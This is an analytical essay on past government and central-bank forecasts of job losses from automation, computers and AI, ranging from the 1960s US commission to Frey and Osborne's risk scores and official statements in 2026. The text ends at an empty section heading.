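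The annual unemployment rate went on falling for the rest of the decade:

| 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |

The Commission, rather than the pessimists, was right about the 1960s, although the Vietnam War complicates the test. Military spending raised demand, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labor force. But military spending is still demand, and the economy absorbed most of the people whom automation had supposedly made redundant.

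BLS had projected for the Commission that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. The projection assumed 3 percent unemployment, because the Commission had told BLS to suppose that neither the public nor its officials would tolerate another period of slow growth in demand. Actual unemployment in 1975 was 8.5 percent, and about 86 million people had jobs, in a count that no longer included 14- and 15-year-olds. The labor force was about 94 million, more than the 91.4 million the projection implied, so there was no lack of people wanting work.

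Automation is a poor explanation for this forecasting error. The unemployment rate had been 4.9 percent in 1973, and it jumped during the recession that followed the rise in oil prices. Mass technological unemployment would have raised productivity growth, but productivity growth was slowing. The Commission's mistake was to assume that governments could and would keep demand high. It did not foresee that inflation would make them reluctant to do so.

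The Commission wrote that if unemployment crept up in future, public policy would be at fault rather than technological change. This weakens its argument, because no unemployment rate alone could have proved it wrong. Rising unemployment together with a sustained surge in productivity would have counted against it, but that combination did not occur.

The Commission took displacement seriously. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. The Commission estimated that between a third and a half of those 14.1 million had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The number of farmers and farmworkers had fallen from 8.2 million to 4.8 million since 1947. The Commission recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work and a guaranteed minimum income for families, but Reuther and four other members complained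 that the report lacked urgency.

It gave an unusually specific warning about nonwhite unemployment in 1975. The rate would be more than five times the national rate if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, and two and a half times if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace. The Black unemployment rate in 1975 was nearly 15 percent, or about 1.7 times the national rate. That ratio was lower than either projection, although it was also narrowed by a recession that put many white workers out of work.

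### Nora and Minc's 30 percent

Zeman (1979), in *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, a survey for the Canadian government, complained that the Commission's report had effectively ended discussion of technological unemployment in the United States and Canada. The microprocessor, which put a computer's processor on one chip, revived the discussion, most strongly in Europe.

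In December 1976 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, asked Simon Nora, a senior inspector at the finance ministry, to study how computers would change French society. Nora and a younger inspector, Alain Minc, reported in January 1978, and their report became a best-seller. The English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc 1980), predicted that linking computers to telecommunications would raise productivity in services as much as it had risen in farming and industry over the previous twenty years. This alarmed Nora and Minc, who headed their discussion "No More New Jobs in the Service Sector", because French services had been absorbing the workers whom farms and factories no longer needed.

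Nora and Minc predicted that new computer systems would allow banks to reduce staff by up to 30 percent over ten years. They added that this did not require dismissals, because the 30 percent measured the extra people banks would otherwise have had to hire. For example, a bank with 1,000 employees that would need 1,300 in ten years to handle its extra business by the old methods could manage with 1,000. Banks had been increasing their staff by 5 to 10 percent a year until shortly before the report, so the prediction meant that this growth would stop.

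Most readers missed the qualification. In Zeman's own summary, 30 percent of employees in banking and insurance become redundant within ten years. Nora and Minc had said explicitly that they could not yet measure the effect on services as a whole, but two French critics, Carré and La Moigne, applied the 30 percent to all 12 million service workers they expected France to have in 1985 and calculated that about four million more people would be out of work. They meant this to discredit the figure, since the national statistics institute's most pessimistic projection was 2.7 million unemployed in total.

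The outcome in banking was close to what they had actually written. Staff numbers held steady at around 400,000 from 1988 to 1996, according to the Commission bancaire, then France's banking regulator. Employment did not collapse, but its earlier growth of 5 to 10 percent a year had ended. The figures start ten years after the report, so they do not show when in that decade the growth stopped.

It also does not show why. *Les marges, l'emploi et la démographie*, which Robert de Massy wrote as director of social affairs at the bank employers' association, describes a government policy from the mid-1980s of making banking cheaper. Margins fell, and because staff made up 60 percent of banks' operating costs, jobs came under pressure. In October 1988 the deputy Claude Dhinnin (1988) asked the finance ministry about the management of bank jobs, and the ministry recommended discussions between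 employers and staff. Nora and Minc had expected competition to force reluctant banks to use the technology, so policy and computers may have affected employment in combination.

They made a similar forecast for insurance, where they thought job savings of about 30 percent were possible within ten years, but they did not repeat the remark about avoided hiring. The banking figures don't show whether they were right about insurers. Their heading, taken literally, was wrong about services in general, because French service employment kept growing through the 1980s.

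Later French estimates were smaller. At a government-sponsored conference in September 1979, researchers presented preliminary estimates for 1985. They expected computerization to eliminate more than 200,000 jobs and create several tens of thousands in services. They also expected total employment to remain stable while a million more people looked for work, which would make growth in the workforce a bigger problem than displacement.

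### The British studies

In June 1978, Britain's prime minister announced that the Central Policy Review Staff, a small group of advisers at the center of government, would lead work on the social and employment effects of microelectronics, according to the official record of Parliament (Hansard, 1978). In July the Department of Employment set up a three-person study group, whose results contributed to the advisers' report. The advisers presented it in December to the National Economic Development Council, where ministers met employers and unions.

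The advisers disputed forecasts that the new technology would put three to five million people out of work. The Marxist writer Chris Harman, who thought the advisers complacent, quotes them as saying that such estimates had "underestimated the new markets" the technology would create. They argued that new products, programming and a growing service sector would all need workers.

Three years later, in January 1982, registered unemployment passed three million, and it stayed near that level until 1987. The pessimists look right about the number, but their explanation does not fit, because Britain had been through a deep recession with high interest rates and a strong pound, and few firms had yet reorganized around microprocessors. Braun (1981), a specialist in technology policy at Aston University, judged in *Futures with Microelectronics* that microelectronics had not caused the slump. By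 1990 unemployment had fallen to about 1.6 million, although computers were far more common. The advisers were probably right about the technology, but a worker who relied on their reassurance in 1978 would have been unprepared for the unemployment that followed.

The Department of Employment published its fuller study, by Sleigh and others, in 1979. An extract in UEFAP's *Industrial Robots*, a page for students of academic English, explains why robots might spread slowly. They were expensive, their hardware and software gave trouble, and managers knew little about them and perhaps feared them. British manufacturers stressed that labor was cheap, so they had little reason to buy robots. They did not rank union resistance high among the obstacles. This is good reasoning about displacement because it starts from what an employer would save rather than what a machine can do. Britain has remained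 a light user of industrial robots by the standards of rich countries.

Ministers avoided giving numbers. In February 1979, the employment minister John Golding told Parliament that nobody could yet say accurately how jobs would be affected (Hansard 1979). His successor, Jim Lester, said in July that counting the unemployed by cause was impracticable and that failing to adopt the technology was the greater threat to jobs (Hansard 1979). Both statements are defensible, but they meant that nobody could later use the official statistics to check whether microelectronics had put people out of work.

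### Why the inquiries came when they did

In October 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a conference in Paris to compare national commissions' conclusions about microelectronics. David, the Stanford economist who summed up the meeting, saw few signs that new information technology was arriving faster than before or saving more labor (*Microelectronics and the Macroeconomic Outlook*, 1982). He attributed the alarm to the weak economy. Twenty years earlier Americans had worried about automation, while Europeans, who then had very little unemployment, hardly discussed it.

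David's explanation fits most of the inquiries, though not the 1955 hearings, which were held during a boom. It also makes the inquiries harder to score, because when governments commission them in response to high or rising unemployment, the business cycle strongly affects what happens next. Unemployment was 5.1 percent when Congress created the American commission and had dropped to 4.0 percent by the time the commission finished its report. The British advisers reported shortly before a recession. The Americans looked wiser than the British mainly because of economic policy over the next few years, which neither group had any special knowledge of, rather than because of technology.

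The General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, reported in *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982) that automation was causing displacement and some unemployment in the short run, but called the probability of a long-run rise in unemployment "unknown". Forecasts available at the time were of little help. *Technology and Employment*, a review of predictions for 1990, found that they ranged from economic expansion to mass unemployment and that many rested on limited analysis.

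### Why losses show up first

The GAO staff could see displacement in 1982 but not what would follow it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) suggests that this is to be expected. It uses census data on American firms to separate those that already existed when computers began to spread from those that started later. An existing firm that installs a computer already has customers, staff and a routine, so it can cut jobs as soon as the machine works. Someone who uses the same computer to start a business has to develop a product and find customers before hiring many people. Those jobs arrive years later, and payroll statistics miss the founders' unpaid work in the meantime.

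By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people, or 42 percent of all payroll employees. Employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. These totals are less informative than they look because the older group can only lose firms, and much the same pattern might appear in an economy without computers. A new restaurant that replaces an old one also counts as job creation at a new firm.

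The comparison between industries is better evidence. Esposito and Zhang ranked 84 industries by their exposure to automation, measured by how closely automation patents of the 1980s matched their employees' work. The table shows how employment differed in an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, in percentage points of its 1978 employment. Standard errors, which measure uncertainty, are in parentheses, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

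| Year | Firms existing before 1977 | Firms started in 1977 or later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) | −4.13 |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) | −3.45 |

The study estimates that new firms had made up about a sixth of the jobs missing from older firms by 1982 and nearly two thirds by 1998. Only the early loss is estimated precisely. The standard error for new firms in 1998 is larger than the estimate, so the true figure could easily be zero. The study gives good evidence that losses at existing firms came early in exposed industries, but only weak evidence that new firms later offset most of them.

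Nora and Minc had described the same sequence in 1978. They wrote of a race between the jobs that higher productivity removes and the jobs that more competitive firms add as their sales grow. The first effect was "definite and short-term", while the second was slower and depended on conditions. They were writing about French industry in general, not new firms in particular, but their account similarly implies that an early count of jobs will include most of the losses and few of the gains.

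The delay also depends on how fast a technology spreads. In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, a sudden improvement in AI reduces paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years, because existing firms and new products have time to expand. The two researchers found no link between exposure to language models and job flows up to early 2026, at either existing or new firms. Their model predicts that result at the current pace of adoption, but the same result would be expected if AI had no effect on jobs.

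### Right about direction, wrong about dates

Checking a forecast of displacement too early can also make it look too pessimistic. Nora and Minc expected massive effects on France's 800,000 secretaries, and expected them quickly because the equipment was cheap and secretaries were too scattered to resist it. If French offices followed the American pattern, in which the large losses came about two decades later, anyone reviewing the prediction after ten years would have wrongly dismissed it. The inquiries were generally right about which work would shrink, first farm and factory labor, then routine office work, but they had little idea how long it would take.

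The inquiries' errors about size were mostly about total unemployment, and they ran in both directions. The American commission's assumption of 3 percent was far too low for 1975, and the popular version of Nora and Minc's 30 percent was far too high for French banking. Forecasts that covered a particular industry and stated what would have happened otherwise, such as Nora and Minc's for banks, came much closer.

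Nora and Minc admitted that their findings were vague about the rate of change, but they claimed some certainty about its direction and magnitude. The rate may matter most to workers. The American commission had pointed out that an employer who cuts jobs no faster than people retire or resign does not have to dismiss anyone. A 30 percent cut over ten years means losing about 3.5 percent of staff a year, which many large employers could manage by hiring fewer replacements. Over three years, the same cut means losing 11 percent a year, and employers would have to dismiss many of those people.

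## Official estimates of the share of jobs at risk

The earlier inquiries into automation and microelectronics seldom estimated how many jobs machines might take. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford gave officials a number to quote when they estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The Bank of England, the White House and the World Bank all used their risk scores, while OECD researchers produced much lower figures. All of these are estimates of exposure to automation, and most of the problems they caused came from people reading them as forecasts.

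### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations they felt confident about. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the official description of each one and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, assuming that enough data were available. They labeled the occupation 1 if the equipment could and 0 if it could not.

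They then needed scores for the other 632 occupations. A US Labor Department database rates occupations on many characteristics, and Frey and Osborne picked nine that they expected to obstruct machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how those nine ratings, x, were related to the 70 labels, and gave every occupation a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

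Here f is a flexible function that the model fits to the labels. A large positive value of f gives a probability near 1, and a large negative value gives a probability near 0.

To check the model, they fitted it to half of the labeled occupations and predicted the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not, the model scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the panel could have been consistently wrong.

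Finally, Frey and Osborne added up employment in the occupations that scored above 0.7. These occupations had 47 percent of the 138 million jobs in the data, or about 65 million. Another 19 percent of jobs were in occupations that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent were in occupations that scored below 0.3. The calculation used the 2010 mix of jobs and left out any new work that technology might create. It also left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine that can do the job.

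### Haldane's 15 million

In November 2015 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, told Britain's Trades Union Congress that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk of automation. Haldane (2015), in *Labour's share*, used Frey and Osborne's scores, which Bank staff had matched to British occupations, but he added them up differently. He multiplied each occupation's probability, p, by the number of people employed in it, N, and summed the results:

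jobs at risk = p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …

The table shows the method for three occupations. Haldane quoted the probabilities from a BBC website, and the job numbers are invented.

| Occupation | Probability | Jobs | Haldane's method | Frey and Osborne's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 0.95 | 200,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Hairdressers | 0.33 | 300,000 | 99,000 | 0 |
| Economists | 0.15 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
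| Total | | 600,000 | **304,000** | **200,000** |

Haldane's method puts 51 percent of these jobs at risk, and Frey and Osborne's puts 33 percent. Haldane's real figures are also higher. His estimate of 15 million was just under half of all British jobs, but only 35 percent of jobs, or about 11 million, were in occupations he classed as high-risk. For the United States, he estimated 80 million, compared with the 65 million implied by Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

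A score of 0.95 is the model's estimated probability that machines could do the whole of an accountant's job, not the share of accountants they could replace. Under the model, either all 200,000 accountants have automatable jobs or none do, and 190,000 is the probability-weighted average of those two possibilities. Adding such averages across the economy gives a middle estimate, but Haldane's "up to" made it sound like a maximum. The true number could be far above or below that estimate, because the same panel's judgments affect every score. The total also counts a third of hairdressers as at risk, although Haldane told his audience that nobody would be choosing a robot to cut their hair any time soon.

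He was otherwise careful, calling the figure a "broad brush estimate" of potentially automatable jobs and saying that such projections "may be far too pessimistic". Much of the speech was about history. British productivity had grown by about 1.1 percent a year since 1750, yet about half the population had jobs, much as in the early 19th century. But he thought machines might this time learn faster than workers could retrain, and he wanted policymakers to prepare for that as a form of insurance.

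The Bank's official forecast, published the week before, showed no sign of 15 million jobs disappearing. It assumed that labor's share of national income would rise back to its historical average, with pay growing faster than productivity. Haldane presented an alternative scenario in which the share stayed flat, perhaps because machines had weakened workers' bargaining power. Pay growth would then be about 3¼ percent after three years instead of 4½ percent, and inflation would stay below target. He used this scenario as one of several arguments against raising interest rates. Its pay and inflation figures were the only dated numbers he connected with technology.

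### How "at risk" became "will be lost"

The press release for the Bank of England speech *Labour's Share* (2015) left out the 15 million figure and said that "many millions" of jobs could be at risk over the next several decades. But in December 2016 the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, mentioned the estimate in a speech, and the Daily Mail ran the headline "Bank Chief: Robots to steal 15M of your jobs". *Robots and the future of your job* (2016), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, pointed out that Carney had given no precise time frame and that Frey and Osborne had made no hard predictions.

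Two weeks later the White House published a report that cited estimates of both 9 and 47 percent. TechRadar used the higher one in its headline, *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over*. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz 2021), a careful academic study of these methods, makes the same mistake. It opens by saying that Frey and Osborne estimated that half of American employment "will be automated" within 20 years.

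Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for their estimates being read as a forecast. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but also that their probabilities could serve as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". A journalist who read only the second passage would have had good reason to call it a forecast.

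### The White House, the OECD and the World Bank

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) did not choose between the estimates that 9 percent and 47 percent of jobs were at risk. It said that if either estimate turned into actual displacement, millions of Americans' livelihoods would be significantly altered. It also reported that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. However, the axis of the accompanying chart is labeled "median probability of automation", so these figures are probably the median probability for each pay band, not shares of jobs.

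The Council of Economic Advisers' own estimate, for self-driving vehicles, was more informative. The Council took six groups of drivers, who held 3.7 million jobs in total, and judged what share of each group's jobs the technology threatened. It chose 80 to 100 percent for heavy-truck drivers but only 30 to 40 percent for school-bus drivers, because someone would still have to look after the children. Multiplying these weights by employment gave 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs "threatened or substantially altered". The arithmetic resembles Haldane's, but a weight of 0.3 here means three jobs in ten, which makes the total much easier to interpret. The Council warned that the change might take years or decades and that it had not counted new jobs. Employment of heavy-truck drivers kept growing until at least 2023.

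The 9 percent estimate came from *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, a 2016 paper for the OECD by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. They objected that Frey and Osborne treated occupations as if they would be automated entirely, when even a high-risk occupation usually includes tasks that are hard to automate. They used an international survey of the tasks workers do in their jobs, and estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's scores. This let them assign different risks to two people with the same job title.

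In another OECD study, in 2018, Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated that 14 percent of jobs were at risk. Broecke, writing for the OECD, adds that they expected another third of jobs to change significantly. The 14 percent is an average across countries. According to Hyee, also writing for the OECD, the figure for the United States was 10 percent, almost the same as the 9 percent in the earlier paper.

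The World Bank changed its emphasis more than the OECD did. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reports that the Bank's *World Development Report* for 2016 applied Frey and Osborne's scores to 40 developing countries. When the 2019 edition came out, the Bank's chief economist, Pinelopi Koujianou Goldberg, said the fear that robots had eliminated jobs was "not supported by the evidence so far". According to the Bloomberg article that quoted her, republished by BenefitsPRO, the report found that growth in East Asian industry had more than made up for the industrial jobs lost in rich countries.

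The two positions are compatible because the scores concern what machines might be able to do later, while Goldberg was describing what had already happened. The 2019 report's finding about East Asia also concerned the worldwide total. New factory jobs in Vietnam do not help workers displaced in Spain, and according to the report, industry's share of employment had fallen by more than ten percentage points in Spain and Britain over two decades.

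### Why the figures differ fivefold

The OECD researchers attributed their lower figure to looking at tasks instead of whole occupations, but two later studies suggest that this explains little of the gap.

Stephany and Lorenz surveyed 35 Austrian experts from industry and machine learning about 100 common occupations, then analyzed the answers with two models. The first used yes-or-no labels, like Frey and Osborne's, for the occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed. The second used the proportion of experts who said yes. Both models ranked broad occupational groups in much the same order, but the first pushed scores towards zero and one, while the second bunched them in the middle. The table uses invented scores for five occupations of equal size to show why this difference matters.

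| Model fitted to | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Share of jobs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Proportions | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0% |

The occupations have the same order and the same average score in both rows, but the share at "high risk" is 40 percent in one and zero in the other. Haldane's method, which adds up the probabilities, would give 50 percent for both. If the OECD researchers had used it, they would probably have published a figure well above 9 percent.

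Coelli and Borland also doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the gap, but they attribute it to the data. The survey the OECD researchers used sorted American workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Averaging over such large groups also pulls scores towards the middle, so fewer of them pass 0.7.

The 0.7 cutoff is arbitrary. Coelli and Borland kept Frey and Osborne's score for each occupation and recalculated the share of American jobs at risk with other cutoffs. The share was 64 percent with a cutoff of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7, 31 percent with 0.9 and 17 percent with 0.95. Changing the cutoff alone can produce an almost fourfold difference.

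The experts' labels matter too, because the rest of the method extends them. The Oxford panel labeled 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors. Coelli and Borland doubt the label for accountants and auditors, because the official task list includes interviewing employees and advising managers on operational changes. The panel also had to assume that data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. People who build a technology may also tend to overrate its effects. In Austria, Stephany and Lorenz asked experts a less demanding question, whether technology would take over a job's typical tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years, and only 63 percent said yes for accountants.

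Frey and Osborne argued that skilled handwork would be hard to automate, yet their risk scores are higher on average for occupations that need more manual dexterity. Coelli and Borland attribute this contradiction to the labels. They also found that the occupations needing the least dexterity and similar skills grew about six percentage points less between 2013 and 2018 than those in the middle third, so the theory may have been more accurate than the scores on this point.

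The labels also date from early 2013. Frey and Osborne thought work requiring originality or social intelligence would be safe for another decade or two, and both they and the OECD researchers found the greatest risk among people with little education. Green, in an OECD chapter that discusses large language models, warns that AI may call into question the established view of who is at risk. BLS's 2026 exposure categories, for example, put web developers and personal financial advisors in the highest group.

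### Tests against employment

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's risk scores on 701 American occupations. Employment in the occupations rated high-risk grew by about 7.4 percent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9 percent in the rest. An occupation with a score of one grew 6.6 percentage points less on average than one with a score of zero. This was the expected direction, but the scores explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. Personal care aides were rated high-risk, but their number nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

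Coelli and Borland then added a much simpler predictor, which economists had used for a decade: whether a job is routine and whether it is mainly manual or mental. Routine mental jobs, such as those of cashiers and file clerks, grew by about 1 percent, and the other groups by 11 or 12 percent. With this predictor included, the effect of Frey and Osborne's scores fell to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so it was not clearly different from zero. Frey and Osborne had designed their method to capture the automation of non-routine work, but there was no clear sign that it did so over these five years.

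That result can be reconciled with Atalay's finding that the same scores would have improved BLS's projections for 2010–19. Atalay tested whether the scores added anything to the BLS projections, not to a measure of routine work. Both results make sense if the scores mostly reflect how routine a job is and BLS had underestimated the decline of routine jobs.

The OECD tested its own risk measure in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), which followed 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and by 18 percent in low-risk ones, so high-risk employment fell by about 10 percent relative to low-risk employment. Marrison, summarizing the study, lists clerical workers, skilled farm workers, and metal and machinery workers among those whose prospects had worsened.

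Employment rose in all 21 countries. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, a policy brief on the study, reports that it rose faster in those with a larger share of jobs at risk. This does not establish that automation risk is good for employment, because there are only 21 countries and many were recovering from deep recessions at different speeds. But it does not support using a country's share of jobs at risk to predict its unemployment. Workers with little education did not fall behind in employment, largely because there were fewer of them as older generations retired.

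Both tests end before the pandemic and before employers could use language models. They show how well the scores predicted the effects of 2010s automation, so they are weak evidence about later AI.

### Can an estimate without a date be wrong?

Frey and Osborne said in 2013 that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Two decades would end in 2033, but the wording allows a defender of the estimate to extend the deadline. As a forecast of job losses, the 47 percent figure is incomplete rather than wrong, because no employment data can refute a claim that machines could do a job at some unstated time.

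Other parts of the work can be tested, and some are probably wrong. The panel's question was about the equipment available in 2013, so its label for accountants was either true or false at the time. One could check it by going through an accountant's tasks with an engineer, without waiting for any jobs to disappear. Coelli and Borland's reading of the task list suggests that the label was false. The rough timeline can also be checked. If all the high-risk jobs disappeared at an even pace over 20 years, a quarter of them would have gone by 2018, but their number had grown. Technologies often spread slowly at first, so this does not settle what happens by 2033, but "relatively soon" was a poor guide to the first five years.

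The American and OECD tests both support the prediction that high-scoring occupations will tend to grow more slowly than low-scoring ones. A student choosing between two careers could reasonably give the scores some weight, though the routine classification would have been at least as useful. The scores are almost no help to a finance ministry in estimating how many people will claim unemployment benefit.

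To turn an exposure estimate into a forecast, an official has to supply at least two more numbers and a date:

jobs cut by the date = exposed jobs × share that employers have tried to automate by then × share of those jobs they cut

If 15 million jobs are exposed, as Haldane estimated, and employers who adopt the technology cut half of the exposed jobs, the losses by 2035 depend on how widely it has been adopted. Adoption covering a fifth of the exposed jobs would eliminate 1.5 million, and adoption covering four fifths would eliminate 6 million. Neither figure includes the jobs that cheaper goods and new products create, so unemployment could rise by much less, or not at all. The White House's weights for drivers roughly estimated the share of exposed jobs that adopters would cut, but neither the White House nor Haldane estimated how fast employers would adopt the technology.

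## Speeches and scenarios by finance ministers and central bankers

Haldane estimated in a speech that 15 million British jobs were at risk, a week after the Bank of England had published an official forecast that did not reflect this estimate. Speeches and interviews are good evidence of what officials were willing to say in public, but their staff may have believed something else. For example, Greenspan's staff disagreed with him about productivity in 1996, and outsiders could confirm this only after the Federal Reserve released transcripts of its meetings. Comparable records for 2026 are not yet available.

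Officials also know that their words can move the economy. Summers (2017), a former US Treasury secretary, warned that a secretary's words "can over time have enormous consequences". Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, described a "hall-of-mirrors problem" in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole (Warsh 2026). Investors trade on what the Fed says, the Fed treats the resulting prices as independent information, and both may miss a change in the economy. A central banker who believes this has good reason to keep quiet about AI and jobs, whatever he privately expects.

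A public statement is easiest to check if it gives a date, a size and a mechanism. Without a date it can never be proved wrong, and without a size even a trivial change will confirm it. The mechanism matters because a recession can make a prediction about technology look right. British pessimists predicted in 1978 that technology would leave three million people unemployed, and unemployment reached that level when they said it would, but because of a recession.

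### Mnuchin's 50 to 100 years

In March 2017 the journalist Mike Allen asked Steven Mnuchin, who had been Treasury secretary for a few weeks, about AI taking American jobs. In the exchange quoted in Boyle's *Treasury chief downplays AI impact on jobs*, Mnuchin said the prospect was so distant that it was "not even on my radar screen". Allen suggested seven years, and Mnuchin answered that he thought it was "50 or 100 more years". His answer put the disruption in 2067 at the earliest, but he did not say how large it would be or how it would happen.

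Summers replied within days, comparing Mnuchin's view to climate change denial and creationism. He accepted that economists could argue about whether technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, and thought the answer was unclear because employment among adult men had been falling for a generation. But he found Mnuchin's timeline indefensible, and predicted that self-driving vehicles would affect millions of jobs "driving and dealing with cars" within 15 years, even on conservative projections. According to *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense*, he later called Mnuchin's statement "extraordinary and clueless", though he also opposed trying to hold the technology back.

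Murray (2017) defended Mnuchin in *Give Mnuchin a Break*. After watching the whole interview, Murray concluded that by "artificial intelligence" Mnuchin meant a machine with general, human-like intelligence, which many experts at the time thought was at least 50 years away. Mnuchin had also praised labor-saving machines, such as a robot that folds towels and frees workers for more productive jobs, and had twice called for more spending on education and training. A commentary on the World Economic Forum's *The robots shouldn't be stopped, but we need to keep things fair* (2017) likewise found that Mnuchin and Summers differed mostly in priorities and emphasis.

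The defense is partly convincing, since someone who welcomes towel-folding robots is not denying that automation exists. But Allen had asked about jobs, and a machine can take over a job without being able to do everything a person can. For example, an insurer can use software to estimate the cost of a dented car door even if the software lacks most human abilities.

Mnuchin's date looks poor in 2026 on either reading. Fed governor Michael Barr told New York economists in February that AI models had met or surpassed human performance on competition-level mathematics and PhD-level science questions. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) explained that this matters for work because older software could do only tasks whose rules somebody had written down, while AI learns from examples and can therefore do complicated tasks that nobody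 knows how to write down. In August Warsh said that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists had predicted a couple of years earlier.

BLS now lists AI as one of the likely causes of the office job losses it expects by 2035, only 18 years after the interview. AI has not taken over American jobs on a large scale, so Mnuchin's claim has not yet been proved wrong if that was all he meant. But it took less than ten years to prove him wrong if he meant that a Treasury secretary could ignore the subject for half a century.

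Summers predicted only that driving jobs would be affected by 2032. The number of heavy-truck drivers was still rising in 2023, but his prediction will be hard to prove wrong because a driver whose truck steers itself on the highway would count as affected. He also wrote in 2017 that AI "is transforming everything from retailing to banking" as well as medical care, yet Federal Reserve staff judged nine years later that its effect on productivity was still small. He was right that Mnuchin's date was much too late, but his description of AI's effects in 2017 was premature.

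An offhand answer in an interview is also a poor substitute for a finance ministry forecast. Nora and Minc, two finance ministry inspectors, gave a size and a period for the disruption they predicted at French banks. In 2016 the White House estimated the size of the effect on drivers and described the mechanism, but gave no firm date. The displacement figures from Britain's OBR are only a scenario, and the Treasury did not produce them, so no minister is committed to them.

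### The Bank of England and the European Central Bank

Haldane returned to the subject in 2018, when he was still the Bank of England's chief economist. He told BBC radio that each of the first three industrial revolutions had a "wrenching and lengthy impact on the jobs market", with many people losing their jobs to machines and struggling to make a living for a long time. ITPro's *AI will cause 'technological unemployment'* reports that he expected displacement on at least the same scale this time, because the new machines would replace mental as well as technical skills. He said the economy would need even more new jobs than in the past to avoid what he called technological unemployment.

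Haldane gave a mechanism and a rough size, but the size is hard to use because historians disagree about how many people earlier machines displaced and for how long, and he gave no date. The headline that AI "will" cause technological unemployment was also stronger than what he said. He said that technological unemployment "has not been a feature of the past" and that whether it would be one in the future was a more open question than before.

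Those two statements about the past seem to conflict. If earlier machines left many people out of work for a long time, that sounds like technological unemployment, but Haldane apparently reserved the term for something that lasts even longer. Someone who loses a job at 45 and never finds another would see little difference between the two, which is one reason officials who use the same words about history can leave audiences with very different impressions.

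Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, drew the opposite lesson from history in February 2024. "Economies adapt, jobs adapt, and we learn to work with it," he told the BBC, without forecasting the timing or size of any effect on jobs. Bailey wrote his doctoral thesis in economic history on the Lancashire cotton industry during the Napoleonic wars (Hogg, 2024, *AI will not be a mass destroyer of jobs*). He believed that people working with machines got better results than machines alone. He also said that nearly a third of the British companies in a Bank survey had made significant investments in AI over the previous year.

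Haldane's warning in 2018 and Bailey's reassurance in 2024 could both be right, because Haldane described the years in which displaced workers look for jobs and Bailey described the economy once they or their children have found them. The two men also held different posts and neither was presenting a Bank forecast, so the difference need not mean that the Bank had changed its mind. The technology had changed, since Haldane spoke more than four years before ChatGPT came out and Bailey more than a year after. If officials' public statements closely followed what machines could do, one would expect the reassurance to have come first and the warning later.

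Bailey's argument depends on people remaining useful alongside the machine, as they did with the power loom and the word processor. But whether a person with a machine does better than the machine alone varies by task, and that advantage can disappear as the machine improves. Economies might still adapt through new products and new tasks, which is a separate reason for optimism.

British data do not yet show which of them is right. The OBR attributes the rise in unemployment in 2026 to an ordinary downturn. To support Haldane's warning, unemployment would have to stay high after the economy recovers.

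The European Central Bank (ECB) published research in November 2023 that leaned towards Bailey's view on jobs but was less optimistic about pay. Hogg reports that it predicted AI would create jobs and suggested that contrary opinions "may be greatly exaggerated", but found "neutral to slightly negative impacts" on earnings. A central bank that watches only employment would miss any such effect on pay. Britain in the 2010s also had high employment and poor pay, but the cause then was weak productivity. If AI lowered pay while productivity rose, the gains would go to the owners of firms.

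### The Federal Reserve in early 2026

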